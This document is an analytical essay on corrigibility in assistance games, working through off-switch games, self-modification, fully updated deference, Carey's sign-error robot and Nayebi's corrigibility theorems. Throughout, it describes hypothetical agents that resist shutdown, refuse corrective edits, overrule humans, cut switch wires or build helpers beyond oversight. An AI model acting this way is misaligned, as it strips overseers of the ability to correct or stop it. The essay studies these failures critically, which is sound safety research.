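A robot with the right kind of goal can still have reasons to edit itself. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves that an optimal agent won't modify itself if three conditions hold: the environment reaches the agent only through its observations and actions, the agent has enough resources for its calculations, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The first two may not hold for an embedded agent.

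The resources used in consulting the human matter most when the robot has little left to learn. In the off-switch example with a human who never errs, the robot gains 4 points by waiting for her when the probability p that the action is good is 0.6, but only 0.1 when p is 0.99. If asking, listening and updating use 0.15 points' worth of time and electricity per decision, then at p = 0.99 the robot does better by 0.05 if it acts at once. It might consider deleting its update rule, for a net gain of 50 points over a thousand such decisions.

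The deletion is permanent, though, so the robot has to consider every decision it might face afterwards. Suppose that in 2 per cent of them p will be only 0.6. The average gain from waiting is then 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.178, which is more than 0.15, so even a robot that has to update every time should keep the rule. It does better still if it can keep the rule and use it only for these hard decisions. It then gains an average of 0.02 × (4 − 0.15) = 0.077 per decision, or 77 points over a thousand, minus any points it loses in recognising which decisions are hard.

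Permanence matters even more if the remaining 1 per cent of doubt is about the same thing every time. For example, the robot may have misunderstood what Harriet means by "tidy", in which case all thousand actions are bad. If it never asks, it expects 9,800 points. If it asks once and follows the answer from then on, it expects 9,900 points, minus the 0.15 lost by asking. A robot that considers one decision at a time doesn't ask, because it expects the answer to gain it only 0.1 points.

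The resources an update uses are usually a reason for a robot to skip it, but seldom a reason to delete its rule for updating. The exception is a robot that expects no more hard decisions and needs the memory for something else, like the agent in Omohundro's example that deletes unused parts of its utility function. Whether the deletion is safe depends on the robot's forecast. If its prior is too narrow, it will underestimate how often it will need the rule, and after the deletion it can't learn that it was wrong.

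Some changes that save computation don't threaten the update rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may rewrite itself to compute faster while behaving in essentially the same way. They worry more about exploration, meaning actions that a designer makes an agent try in order to test its beliefs. A robot that wrongly believes Harriet dislikes green tea will never serve it and never discover its mistake, so the designer might have it serve a random tea one morning in twenty. If the robot expects to lose 2 points on each trial, it expects the arrangement to lose it 0.1 points a day on average and has a reason to remove it. A robot has the same reason to remove any rule that makes it ask more questions than its beliefs justify.

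An edit can also damage a robot's learning while appearing to improve the robot. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes a *utility-learning tension*, in which an agent may choose an edit because it raises some score on the evidence so far, even though it removes the conditions that let the agent learn from new evidence. Suppose a robot buys Harriet flowers and predicts her reaction from the type of flower alone, which gets 17 of her last 20 reactions right. After an edit that lets it also use the date and the weather, it can fit all 20. But when she says "no lilies" on a wet Tuesday, it may conclude only that she dislikes lilies on wet Tuesdays.

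In statistics, the *capacity* of a family of models is a measure of the variety of patterns it can fit. The usual guarantees of learning, which hold whatever the source of the data, survive self-modification only if one fixed limit on capacity covers every family that the agent's edits can lead to. Without such a limit, according to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), what the agent learns from a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases, and "feedback becomes toothless". A robot that ranked edits by Harriet's expected payoff would count this as a loss, but often designers can only give it a score for how well each edit fits past data, which doesn't reflect the loss.

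### When someone reads the code

Modification independence, the premise that the world responds only to what the robot does, fails once Harriet can open the robot's files. Everitt and colleagues call the premise reasonable if an agent's internals have some integrity. An assistant whose owner inspects it doesn't meet that condition, and the resulting edits may be good for her.

In the block-building task, a robot whose initial probability for shape A is 0.3 always builds shape B, so it satisfies 70 per cent of users. It could rewrite its update rule so that a block at the side means A and a block on top means B. Users who read the new rule would get the right shape every time. Brown's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares ways of responding to the same evidence, and this edit changes the evidence the human provides.

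Some users will not read the new code and will go on placing blocks as if they were building alone. Those who want A still get it, but half of those who want B put their block at the side and get A, so the new rule satisfies 0.3 + 0.35 = 65 per cent of these users. The edit therefore raises the average payoff if more than one user in seven reads the code. A designer can remove the robot's motive for the edit by choosing a good convention and teaching it to users before switching the robot on, though the robot may later meet a signal that nobody planned for.

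An edit that people can see may be worthwhile even when it removes all of the robot's uncertainty. Take the robot that gains 0.178 per decision on average by asking Harriet, and suppose that having to stay near her phone in case it asks loses her 0.5 per decision. If she reads in its code that it can never ask, she can go out, and the pair gain a net 0.322 per decision. The deletion would convince her more than a promise not to ask, because the robot would want to break the promise on a hard decision but can't undo the deletion.

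This is Shulman's revenge case with a friend in place of the opponent. The robot isn't deceiving Harriet, and she is better off if the numbers it supplied are all right, but she has given up the chance to correct them. A less drastic edit would let the robot interrupt her only when p is below some published level. That would keep most of the benefit of asking on hard decisions and might still let her go out most days.

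### Small errors that grow

The theorem that realistic agents won't make harmful edits to themselves assumes that the agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, examines agents that fall slightly short of this. It defines an *ε-optimizer* as an agent whose expected total utility is within ε of the best possible. If utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the agent's expected total utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

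Without self-modification, an agent that is within ε of the best in every situation stays within ε. With self-modification, an agent that starts within ε can, by step t, expect to lose as much as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available from that step on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the most the agent can ever expect is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it has reached 10, so the agent may be achieving nothing at all.

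The cause is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at the start, so a loss that looks negligible from the start can be very large when it occurs. Tětek and his co-authors construct an agent that comes close to the worst case. It does the right thing for a set number of steps, handing over to a new program at each one, and every program after that does the wrong thing. With the same numbers, it works perfectly for 44 steps. The loss from step 45 onwards is 10 when measured at step 45, but measured at the start it is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted 0.1.

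For an assistant, the bad program could be one that no longer updates on what Harriet says. A robot choosing successors today would assign almost the same value to keeping the update rule indefinitely as to dropping it on day 45. A higher discount factor only postpones the problem. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss takes nearly 700 steps to reach its maximum.

The loss from mistaken beliefs and values doesn't grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. Such agents still pick the best program by standards that are almost right, so they don't approve a successor that gradually abandons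 those standards.

Many practical shortcuts affect the choice itself. The post on value learners describes an agent that can look only N steps ahead. It wants its successor to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the next one N − 2, so that all of them care about the same stretch of time. A robot that plans for Monday to Wednesday doesn't want Tuesday's robot to sacrifice anything for Thursday. Suppose asking a question loses 1 unit of value today and gains 0.3 a day for thirty days. The question is worth asking, since the gains total 9, but only 0.9 of that falls within the robot's three days, so the robot won't ask. It would also give up the ability to ask if that saved it anything.

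An embedded robot never has enough computing power to examine every successor it might build, so it will always need a shortcut, though its designer can choose a better one. The growth result comes from a simplified model in which the agent is not part of its world and can make any edit at any time. It is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, since those errors would also affect its reasoning about them.

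Their model also leaves out human correction, which assistance games are meant to provide. Someone who noticed the decline early could stop it if the program running at that point still treated her objection as evidence.

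## Whether kept uncertainty means continued deference

An assistant that keeps its update rule still treats Harriet's objections as evidence, but it may overrule them because other evidence can outweigh them. Yudkowsky expects this overruling to be normal once machines are good at learning what people want, and he calls it the *problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that has learned all it can about its goal has no further reason to let people decide for it, and a machine that foresees this may stop deferring before it has learned anything.

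*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky wrote for, applies the argument to any machine with a *meta-utility function*, a rule that assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions and specifies what evidence bears on them. In an assistance game, the robot's prior over θ and its update rule together form a meta-utility function.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

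Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is converting Harriet's spare room. It thinks she wants a study, a gym or a nursery, each with probability 1/3. The room she wants is worth 100 to her and either of the others is worth 0. The robot starts on a study and sees her walking towards its off switch. Since it believes she knows what she wants, it rules out the study and gives the gym and the nursery a probability of 1/2 each. It now has five options:

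- carry on with the study, worth 0
- build a gym, worth 50 on average
- build a nursery, also worth 50 on average
- build a compromise, half gym and half nursery, worth 60 whichever she wants
- switch itself off and let her convert the room, which she would do less well than the robot but with the right room in mind, worth 70

The robot switches itself off. In general, it does so when

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

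where U₂ and U₃ are the remaining candidates, c is the robot's best compromise between them, and v₂ and v₃ are what the human would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right. Harriet doesn't have to be as good a builder as the robot. She only has to know which room to build, and this matters more when the candidates have little in common. Arbital gives a case where it wouldn't be enough. If the only possible goals were a universe full of paperclips and a universe full of staples, filling half with each would probably score better than anything people would do.

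So far, uncertainty has led the robot to defer. But it has a sixth option, which is to stay on, find out whether she wants a gym or a nursery, and then build the one she wants. If finding out loses 5 points, this option is worth 95, so the robot prefers it to switching off.

On Monday the machine is completely unsure whether it will be building a gym or a nursery, but it can predict that it will know by Friday, and that the knowledge will be useless if it is off. It therefore already has a reason on Monday to keep Harriet away from the switch. Switching it off would be the better choice only if she could do more than 95 points' worth of work by herself, and this will be true less often as machines get better at learning and building.

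Arbital discusses making the robot believe that it can't learn the answer. This fails because deference and learning both depend on Harriet's actions reflecting what she wants. If nothing she does could reveal whether she wants a gym or a nursery, the robot has no reason to expect her to build the right one, so switching off is no longer worth 70. She might build a plain room that suited either purpose, which would reveal nothing, but the robot could probably build a better one. And if no observation bears on the question, the robot can average the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, and pursue the result as a fixed goal.

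### How learning lowers the limit on human error

The off-switch game shows the same effect. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot inclined to act waits for the human only if the human's error rate, ε, is below 1 − p, where p is the robot's probability that the action is good. This limit approaches 0 as p approaches 1, falling from 40 per cent at p = 0.6 to 0.01 per cent at p = 0.9999.

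A robot can reach that point after a single approval. Suppose it starts at p = 0.6 with a human who errs 2 per cent of the time, and she approves the action. Her "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.02, or 49, which raises p to about 0.987. The limit on her error rate is now 1.3 per cent, which her 2 per cent exceeds, so the next time the same action comes up, the robot goes ahead without asking. Its prior and update rule have not changed. If she objected before it acted, p would fall back to 0.6 and it would ask again, but it now acts without giving her a chance to object.

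The stakes matter too. If a good action gains G on average and a bad one loses L, a robot inclined to act waits when

ε < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L).

With G = 10 and L = 1,000, a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure still defers to a human who errs up to 9 per cent of the time. With equal stakes, it would tolerate an error rate of only 0.1 per cent. A robot that gives more weight to large losses therefore defers for longer, but the error rate it tolerates still falls as evidence makes it more certain. At 99.999 per cent certainty, it again tolerates only 0.1 per cent.

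In the hotel example, Neth calculates that Rob, who is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the booking, stops deferring to her once her error rate passes about 1.2 per cent. The limit is low because Alice would lose much less from a bad booking than she would gain from a good one. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would book without asking.

Neth doubts that we could prevent this by building Rob to assume that people never give misleading answers. People do lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A machine that couldn't allow for this would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and few people would use it for anything important.

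Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks sensible if his prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior it can look terrible. In Russell's example, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob were confident enough that people would approve, he might carry it out without asking. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Neth objects that if deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

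### A wrong prior protects itself

Designers also cannot count on correcting the prior later. Yudkowsky classes priors as *reflectively consistent degrees of freedom*, features that a self-improving AI has no reason of its own to correct. He includes decision theories too, so an AI may see no reason to change a way of making decisions that leads to behaviour we dislike.

A bad prior might, for instance, leave an AI open to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward, and the AI pays because it judges that even a tiny chance of such a reward is worth the money. Learning more physics wouldn't necessarily correct this.

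The argument that a self-rewriting robot would keep its uncertainty applies equally whether the robot's prior is good or bad, because the robot judges each edit to itself by the prior it already has.

Suppose Harriet wants none of the three conversions, because the spare room was her father's and she wants it left as it is. Leaving it alone is worth 0, and any conversion is worth −200. The robot's prior assigns this possibility zero probability, so when she objects to every plan, the robot attributes her objections to indecision. An engineer then offers to add the missing hypothesis. The robot predicts that its edited successor, given everything Harriet has said, would leave the room alone. By the robot's current beliefs, that is worth 0, compared with 95 for continuing, so it refuses the edit. For a similar reason, it would refuse to freeze its beliefs.

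The engineer would have done better to make the offer earlier. Before Harriet had objected to anything, the robot would have expected the extra hypothesis to make almost no difference, so it would have had little reason to resist.

Arbital uses T for the utility function that the machine would end up with after updating on all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. Some doubts may remain even then, but the machine averages over them, so T works like an ordinary utility function. If people try to give the machine a meta-utility function that would lead to something other than T, it has as much incentive to resist, despite its uncertainty, as a machine with a fixed goal would have if they tried to change that goal.

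### A sign error and an ignored shutdown order

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey works out what happens when the robot's reward formula is wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. The robot has the correct prior over θ, but in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The robot assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong.

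The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. Her advice may convince the robot that θ is 1, but this only makes the risky action look better. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ really is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is −1.05.

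Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has taken the risky action but before the damage is done. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and so ignores the order. Its uncertainty about θ is exactly what the designers intended, but that uncertainty doesn't affect the part of the calculation that is wrong.

If this robot could rewrite itself, it would also refuse to correct the error. Without advice, it expects an average of 28 from the risky action. A successor with the right sign would take the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1, but that behavior is worth only 1.5 under the faulty formula.

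The theorems about assistance games don't cover this case because they assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. Carey notes that a mistaken prior causes the same problem. A check on the robot's model may not catch the mistake. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should follow orders for a set number of steps while testing how well it can predict them. If it predicts them well, it begins to act on its own judgement, and if not, it defers permanently. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action. It predicts perfectly that the human will order "the action", passes the test, and from then on always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently loses the ability to obey.

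A robot built to always shut down when told to does better. The human can first recommend the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can give the order, it will, and the expected loss returns.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a working robot will shut itself down and get nothing done. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected has the same weakness as Armstrong's compensation scheme, since the robot would give up the switch for any small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify and which works even when the prior and the reward formula are wrong, along with some incentive for the robot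 to keep it. He thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one.

### When refusing to switch off is a mistake

Defenders of assistance games reply that refusing to switch off is harmful only if the robot is wrong about what people want. If Harriet does want a gym or a nursery, a robot that stays on may annoy her, but by her own standards she gets 95 from it and only 70 from one that obeys. The spare-room robot did harm because its prior excluded her true preference, and such a prior is a problem for any machine that learns. On this view, the argument about deference adds little to the older worry about bad priors.

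The numbers support part of this reply. Suppose the robot had initially assigned a 1 per cent probability to the possibility that Harriet wants the room left alone, and that each of her objections is ten times as likely if she does. After two objections, the probability is about 50 per cent. Switching off is then worth about 35, and staying on to find out is worth about 45, because the robot would learn to leave the room alone if that is what she wants. So it still refuses to switch off, but it does her little harm. After a third objection, the probability is 91 per cent and the robot switches itself off. The initial 1 per cent was enough to prevent the disaster, but not to make the robot obey the first time.

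Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on these questions. Russell's most interesting reply is that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it too. The robot should therefore announce that it intends to keep observing and let the human refuse. It would have reason to ask unless it already knew what she would decide. If observing is harmless, he sees nothing to worry about.

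This works if some hypothesis in the robot's prior explains why Harriet would refuse. In the original spare-room example, none does. Every hypothesis the robot considers implies that she gains by letting it stay on, so it is already sure that a rational Harriet would agree. If she presses the switch anyway, a robot that allows for human error will conclude that she has made a mistake. A robot that assumes she never errs has given the press a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for an event with probability zero. Either way, the theorem gives no protection when her objection matters most.

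Russell answers that a robot could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He adds that if the robot ends up with a slightly wrong utility function, one that gets people 99.9 per cent of what the true one would, they will probably still do far better than they could on their own.

Yudkowsky expects that a machine following any rule anyone can now write down would gather all the evidence worth gathering and still end up with an average utility function very far from human values. He also points out that the machine can stop learning while still uncertain. It stops when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it, and then pursues whatever average utility function it has.

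Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected. Neither has proved his answer. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent depends on the learned function giving results close to those of the true one, and a similar formula doesn't guarantee similar results. Carey's faulty formula, for example, differs from the correct one by a single sign. Yudkowsky is generalising from the proposals he has seen, and doesn't show that a rule with good results is impossible. He agrees that a correct rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. Russell compares such a rule to an algorithm for square roots, which is far easier to write down than the square root of a trillion-digit number.

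How much the argument matters also depends on how long the machine keeps learning. A machine with a good prior has strong reasons to learn for a long time before it does anything drastic. If it had a billion years to act, it would be worth using a thousand of them to learn a single fact about human preferences, provided the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. People might use that time to find mistakes in the prior. But a machine whose prior omits the truth may calculate that it has nothing important left to learn and stop early.

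Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect people from a mistake in the rule for resolving that uncertainty, though it doesn't show that an assistance-game machine would harm anyone. Researchers who wanted an off switch as insurance against such a mistake still need some other safeguard. His opponents have shown that, with the right prior and an accurate model of human behaviour, people wouldn't need that insurance, and a machine that sometimes overrules them could be good for them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes this as a debate over whether the behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues held, or a bug, as Carey did. It is a feature only when the model is right, and people would like the switch to work even when the model is wrong.

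### Deferring about the prior itself

Christiano proposes that a machine should also defer to people about its prior and decision theory. One worry is that its temporary prior and decision theory could cause a catastrophe before the machine replaced them. Christiano finds this unconvincing, particularly for what he calls act-based agents, which choose each action according to what their users would want them to do at that moment and don't pursue a distant goal of their own. He knows of no compelling example in which such an agent would go badly wrong because of its temporary prior. It also seems to him that blackmail and Pascal's mugging, which affect other designs, don't arise.

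This could have saved the spare room. If the robot's goal had included using whatever prior Harriet would endorse after thinking about it, the robot would have treated the engineer's offer as useful advice. It could have done so even if it had previously ruled out her true preference, as long as it thought its list of possibilities might be incomplete.

However, the robot still needs a rule to work out what she would endorse, and that rule can be wrong too. Suppose the rule counts only what she says while calm, and she is never calm when talking about her father's room. The robot will disregard everything she says about the room and, by the argument about T, will resist a change to the rule. Christiano's proposal lets people correct many more mistakes, which may be enough in practice, but it leaves at least one rule that the machine judges by its own standards. Yudkowsky says that if the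 designers of such a system left out a line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it later.

Arbital suggests that a real solution would need a machine that can believe its reasoning about its goal is flawed, and will still be flawed after accounting for this. Ordinary updating doesn't produce this belief, because a machine that sees people approaching the switch revises its probabilities and then trusts the revised ones. Arbital compares this belief to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's decisions almost perfectly, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Whenever the man settles on one city, he has reason to think he should have chosen the other. A machine in a similar position about its goal might conclude that only shutting down avoids the problem. Nobody has turned this suggestion into a working design, and decision theorists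 disagree about what the man should do.

### Getting a trained program to reason like an assistant

All of these arguments assume that designers can choose a machine's prior and update rule. An assistance game specifies what a helpful machine would compute but not how to build one, just as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition describes a desirable goal without explaining how to build something that pursues it. Astral Codex Ten raises this objection from MIRI's side. Developers make most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a program to score better on a chosen measure, and this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human preferences.

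Russell replies that this applies to deep learning, not to AI in general. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, combines a trained network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems may have more parts that people can program directly. Yudkowsky grants that developers can train a system to pursue a clear goal in an artificial environment whose rules they know, but he denies that they know how to make one pursue things in the outside world, such as actual paperclips, when it receives only camera data.

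It is harder to make a program's goal refer to human preferences than to paperclips. Training only constrains what a program does on the examples its developers use, and very different programs can behave identically on all of them. Suppose two kitchen robots always ask Harriet before throwing food away during training. One asks because it is unsure what she wants to keep, while the other has learned to ask whenever it sees a fridge like the ones in its training kitchens. In a house with a walk-in larder instead of a fridge, the first still asks, but the second starts throwing food away without asking. The off-switch theorem describes only the first robot, and the developers could not have told from behavior in training which one they had built.

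## Proofs that successors will also accept correction

Even if a robot had an incentive to keep Carey's shutdown module, it would need a separate incentive to put the module into any machines it builds. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or switch it off, avoid deceiving people, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. They also explicitly require that any new agents it creates be corrigible. A proof of corrigibility would therefore combine the two proof targets by showing that a machine defers and that its deference tiles.

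### One button and two utility functions

Soares and colleagues study a small version of the problem. The agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function Uₙ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function that meets five requirements:

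1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use Uₛ if the shutdown button is pressed and Uₙ otherwise. Suppose working is worth 10, shutting down is worth 3, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects 6.5, so it would give up 1 point to lock the button away and get 9. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent would give up a point to make sure it is switched off, perhaps by alarming someone into pressing the button.

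*Utility indifference*, which applies Armstrong's compensation scheme to the shutdown button, removes both incentives by adding a correction to Uₛ:

f(a₁) = E(Uₙ | no press; a₁) − E(Uₛ | press; a₁),

where a₁ is the agent's first action. After any first action, the agent now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. It still shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on its second action. But its expected utility for a₁ is always E(Uₙ | no press; a₁), so it chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button.

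This makes the fourth requirement fail. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent on a building site writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 100 by Uₙ, and writing a stop command takes effort worth 0.01. If someone presses the button, Uₛ is −1,000 if the machinery keeps going and 0 if everything stops. With the stop command, the agent expects 99.99 whether or not there is a press. Without it, the agent expects 100 if there is no press, and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 if there is one, so it leaves the command out. The correction compensates the agent for any harm its successors do during a shutdown, however large.

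The third requirement fails too. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It can also build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(Uₙ | no press) rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this, but they find the problem with successors harder. An agent that behaves exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser until the press can't also use any resources to keep its successors obedient. Telling it to put preserving obedience above everything else would be no better, since it might use enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

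### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, drops the aim of building an agent that behaves like an ordinary maximiser until someone presses the button. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower-weighted score can outweigh a failure on a higher-weighted one. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any impact the agent has on the low-impact score is at least 0.5.

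| Score | How the agent earns or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Loses up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | Loses up to 1 for changing a list of other measures, such as whether the power supply works | 5 |
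| Task | The value of the outcome to the human | 1 |

Nayebi's first theorem covers one round of the partially observable off-switch game, in a version where the assistant can send a message. According to the theorem, an optimal assistant always waits, does not lie, has the least possible impact and then does the task as well as it can.

The proof changes one choice at a time. Replacing "act" with "wait" gains 20 points on deference and loses at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact, 2 on the task and none on switch access). Waiting is therefore always better by at least 1 point. Replacing a lie with a true statement or silence gains 12 points and loses at most 7. Avoiding an impact gains at least 2.5 and loses at most 2.

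Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this agent waits no matter how confident it is or how often the human makes mistakes. Letting the agent send messages reduces the human's loss from this waiting. In the file-deletion example, the payoff was 1 when the assistant always asked and 1.75 when it sometimes acted alone. If the assistant always asks and says whether its code is legacy or modern, the human can make the right decision in all four cases, and the payoff rises to 2.

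The earlier robot deferred because it expected the human's decision to improve the outcome, whereas Nayebi's agent defers because it gets points for deferring. The theorem therefore proves only that the agent's other scores can't outweigh those points, not that deferring helps anyone. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, so the human ends up with −2 even though the agent is perfectly corrigible. To guarantee the human at least 0 on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human refuses whenever acting looks worse than switching off, and that switching off at the start is worth at least 0 on average.

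A second theorem allows for error. If the agent's learned utility is never wrong by more than ε₁, and its plan is within ε₂ of the best, the probability of a failure is at most

(ε₂ + 4ε₁) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The Δs are the safety margins from the three replacements, here 1, 5 and 0.5. With both errors at 0.001, the bound is 1.6 per cent.

Nayebi's abstract describes the scores as learned to a small *mean-squared* error, but the theorem needs a small *maximum* error. A truthfulness score that is completely wrong about one situation in a million can have a tiny mean-squared error but the largest possible maximum error. Developers can estimate average error from test data, but the maximum covers every possible situation, including a kitchen with a walk-in larder when none of the training kitchens had one.

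### When the future counts

The third theorem covers a game of T rounds, in which the agent adds up its scores with a discount factor γ. Its actions now include *spawn*, which starts a new agent.

Over several rounds, points for deference can give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. If an agent with the weights above expects the human to switch it off in this round, waiting earns it 10 deference points and nothing afterwards. If it instead cuts the wire to the switch without asking, it loses 10 points now and up to 12 for tampering, but it can then earn deference points by waiting for the human's decision in every later round. With γ = 0.9 and a very long game, those later rounds are worth about 90 points, so the agent cuts the wire.

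Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring every margin to be larger than

2Bₘγ / (1 − γ),

where Bₘ is the sum of the first four weights plus the task weight times its maximum score. This is a severe condition. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and Bₘ is more than four times that weight, because the three weights above it are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) has to be less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 at best, but that calculation ignores the larger weights. At γ = 1/9, a point two rounds from now counts for about a hundredth of a point today, so the theorem covers only agents that barely plan ahead.

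For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. But if every round has the same cap c, no margin can exceed 2c, while the later rounds can make a difference of up to 2cγ/(1 − γ). When γ is 1/2 or more, that difference can be at least as large as any margin, so a uniform cap can't help.

An agent with no errors that meets the condition never fails. With errors, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor

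1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

With γ = 0.05, this is about 168,000 after five rounds and 539 billion after ten, so even a tiny error makes the bound useless. Discounting causes the problem, as it did for the slightly irrational agents that Tětek and his co-authors studied.

The theorem's other two parts guarantee even less. Nayebi measures loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives e^(−λ²/2T) as an upper bound on the probability that it ever passes a level λ in T rounds. Since λ is less than 1, this bound is never below 60 per cent, and for λ = 0.5 over ten rounds it is almost 99 per cent. The guarantee of benefit to the human can apply only if the agent's expected task score in every safe round equals the maximum possible score, and even then the formula permits no error.

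### Inheritance assumed and inheritance derived

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds requires every spawned agent to be corrigible as well. The third theorem meets this requirement by defining *spawn* so that it copies the parent's values into the new agent. The proof covers the parent's own choices but does not address whether the parent would prefer a different kind of successor. The theorem therefore assumes goal stability across generations.

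If *spawn* could also create a helper without these values, the parent might well create one, because it earns deference points only for its own waiting. It would ask the human before creating the helper, but once the human had agreed, it would lose no deference points when the helper acted without permission. If such a helper were slightly more useful, the parent would have a reason to propose it, unless the low-impact score happened to measure something that the helper would change. This resembles the building site, except that the human can reject the machinery beforehand.

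Even perfect copying would leave two problems. The theorem bounds the parent's failures but doesn't count those of its descendants. If each of a hundred helpers has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. The copying rule also covers only what the designers classify as spawning. A gardening robot that programs a sprinkler to run all summer, with no way to cancel it, has made something the off switch can't stop, without ever using *spawn*.

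A revised *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which Nayebi published in February 2026, goes some way towards deriving stability. The low-impact score now includes a measure of whether the agent's own values and weights are unchanged, so the agent loses points for altering them or getting a human to do so. If there are ten measures, changing this one alone loses a tenth of the low-impact weight, and Nayebi's conditions make that loss large enough to outweigh any gain on the task in that round. The measure doesn't cover the values of a separate helper, though. It also gives the agent a reason to resist people who want to correct a mistake in its values, even though corrigibility is supposed to allow such corrections.

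The formulas similarly discourage repairs, because they penalise any change in whether the switch works. Mending a broken switch loses as many points as breaking a working one, but Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that tends to make the repair.

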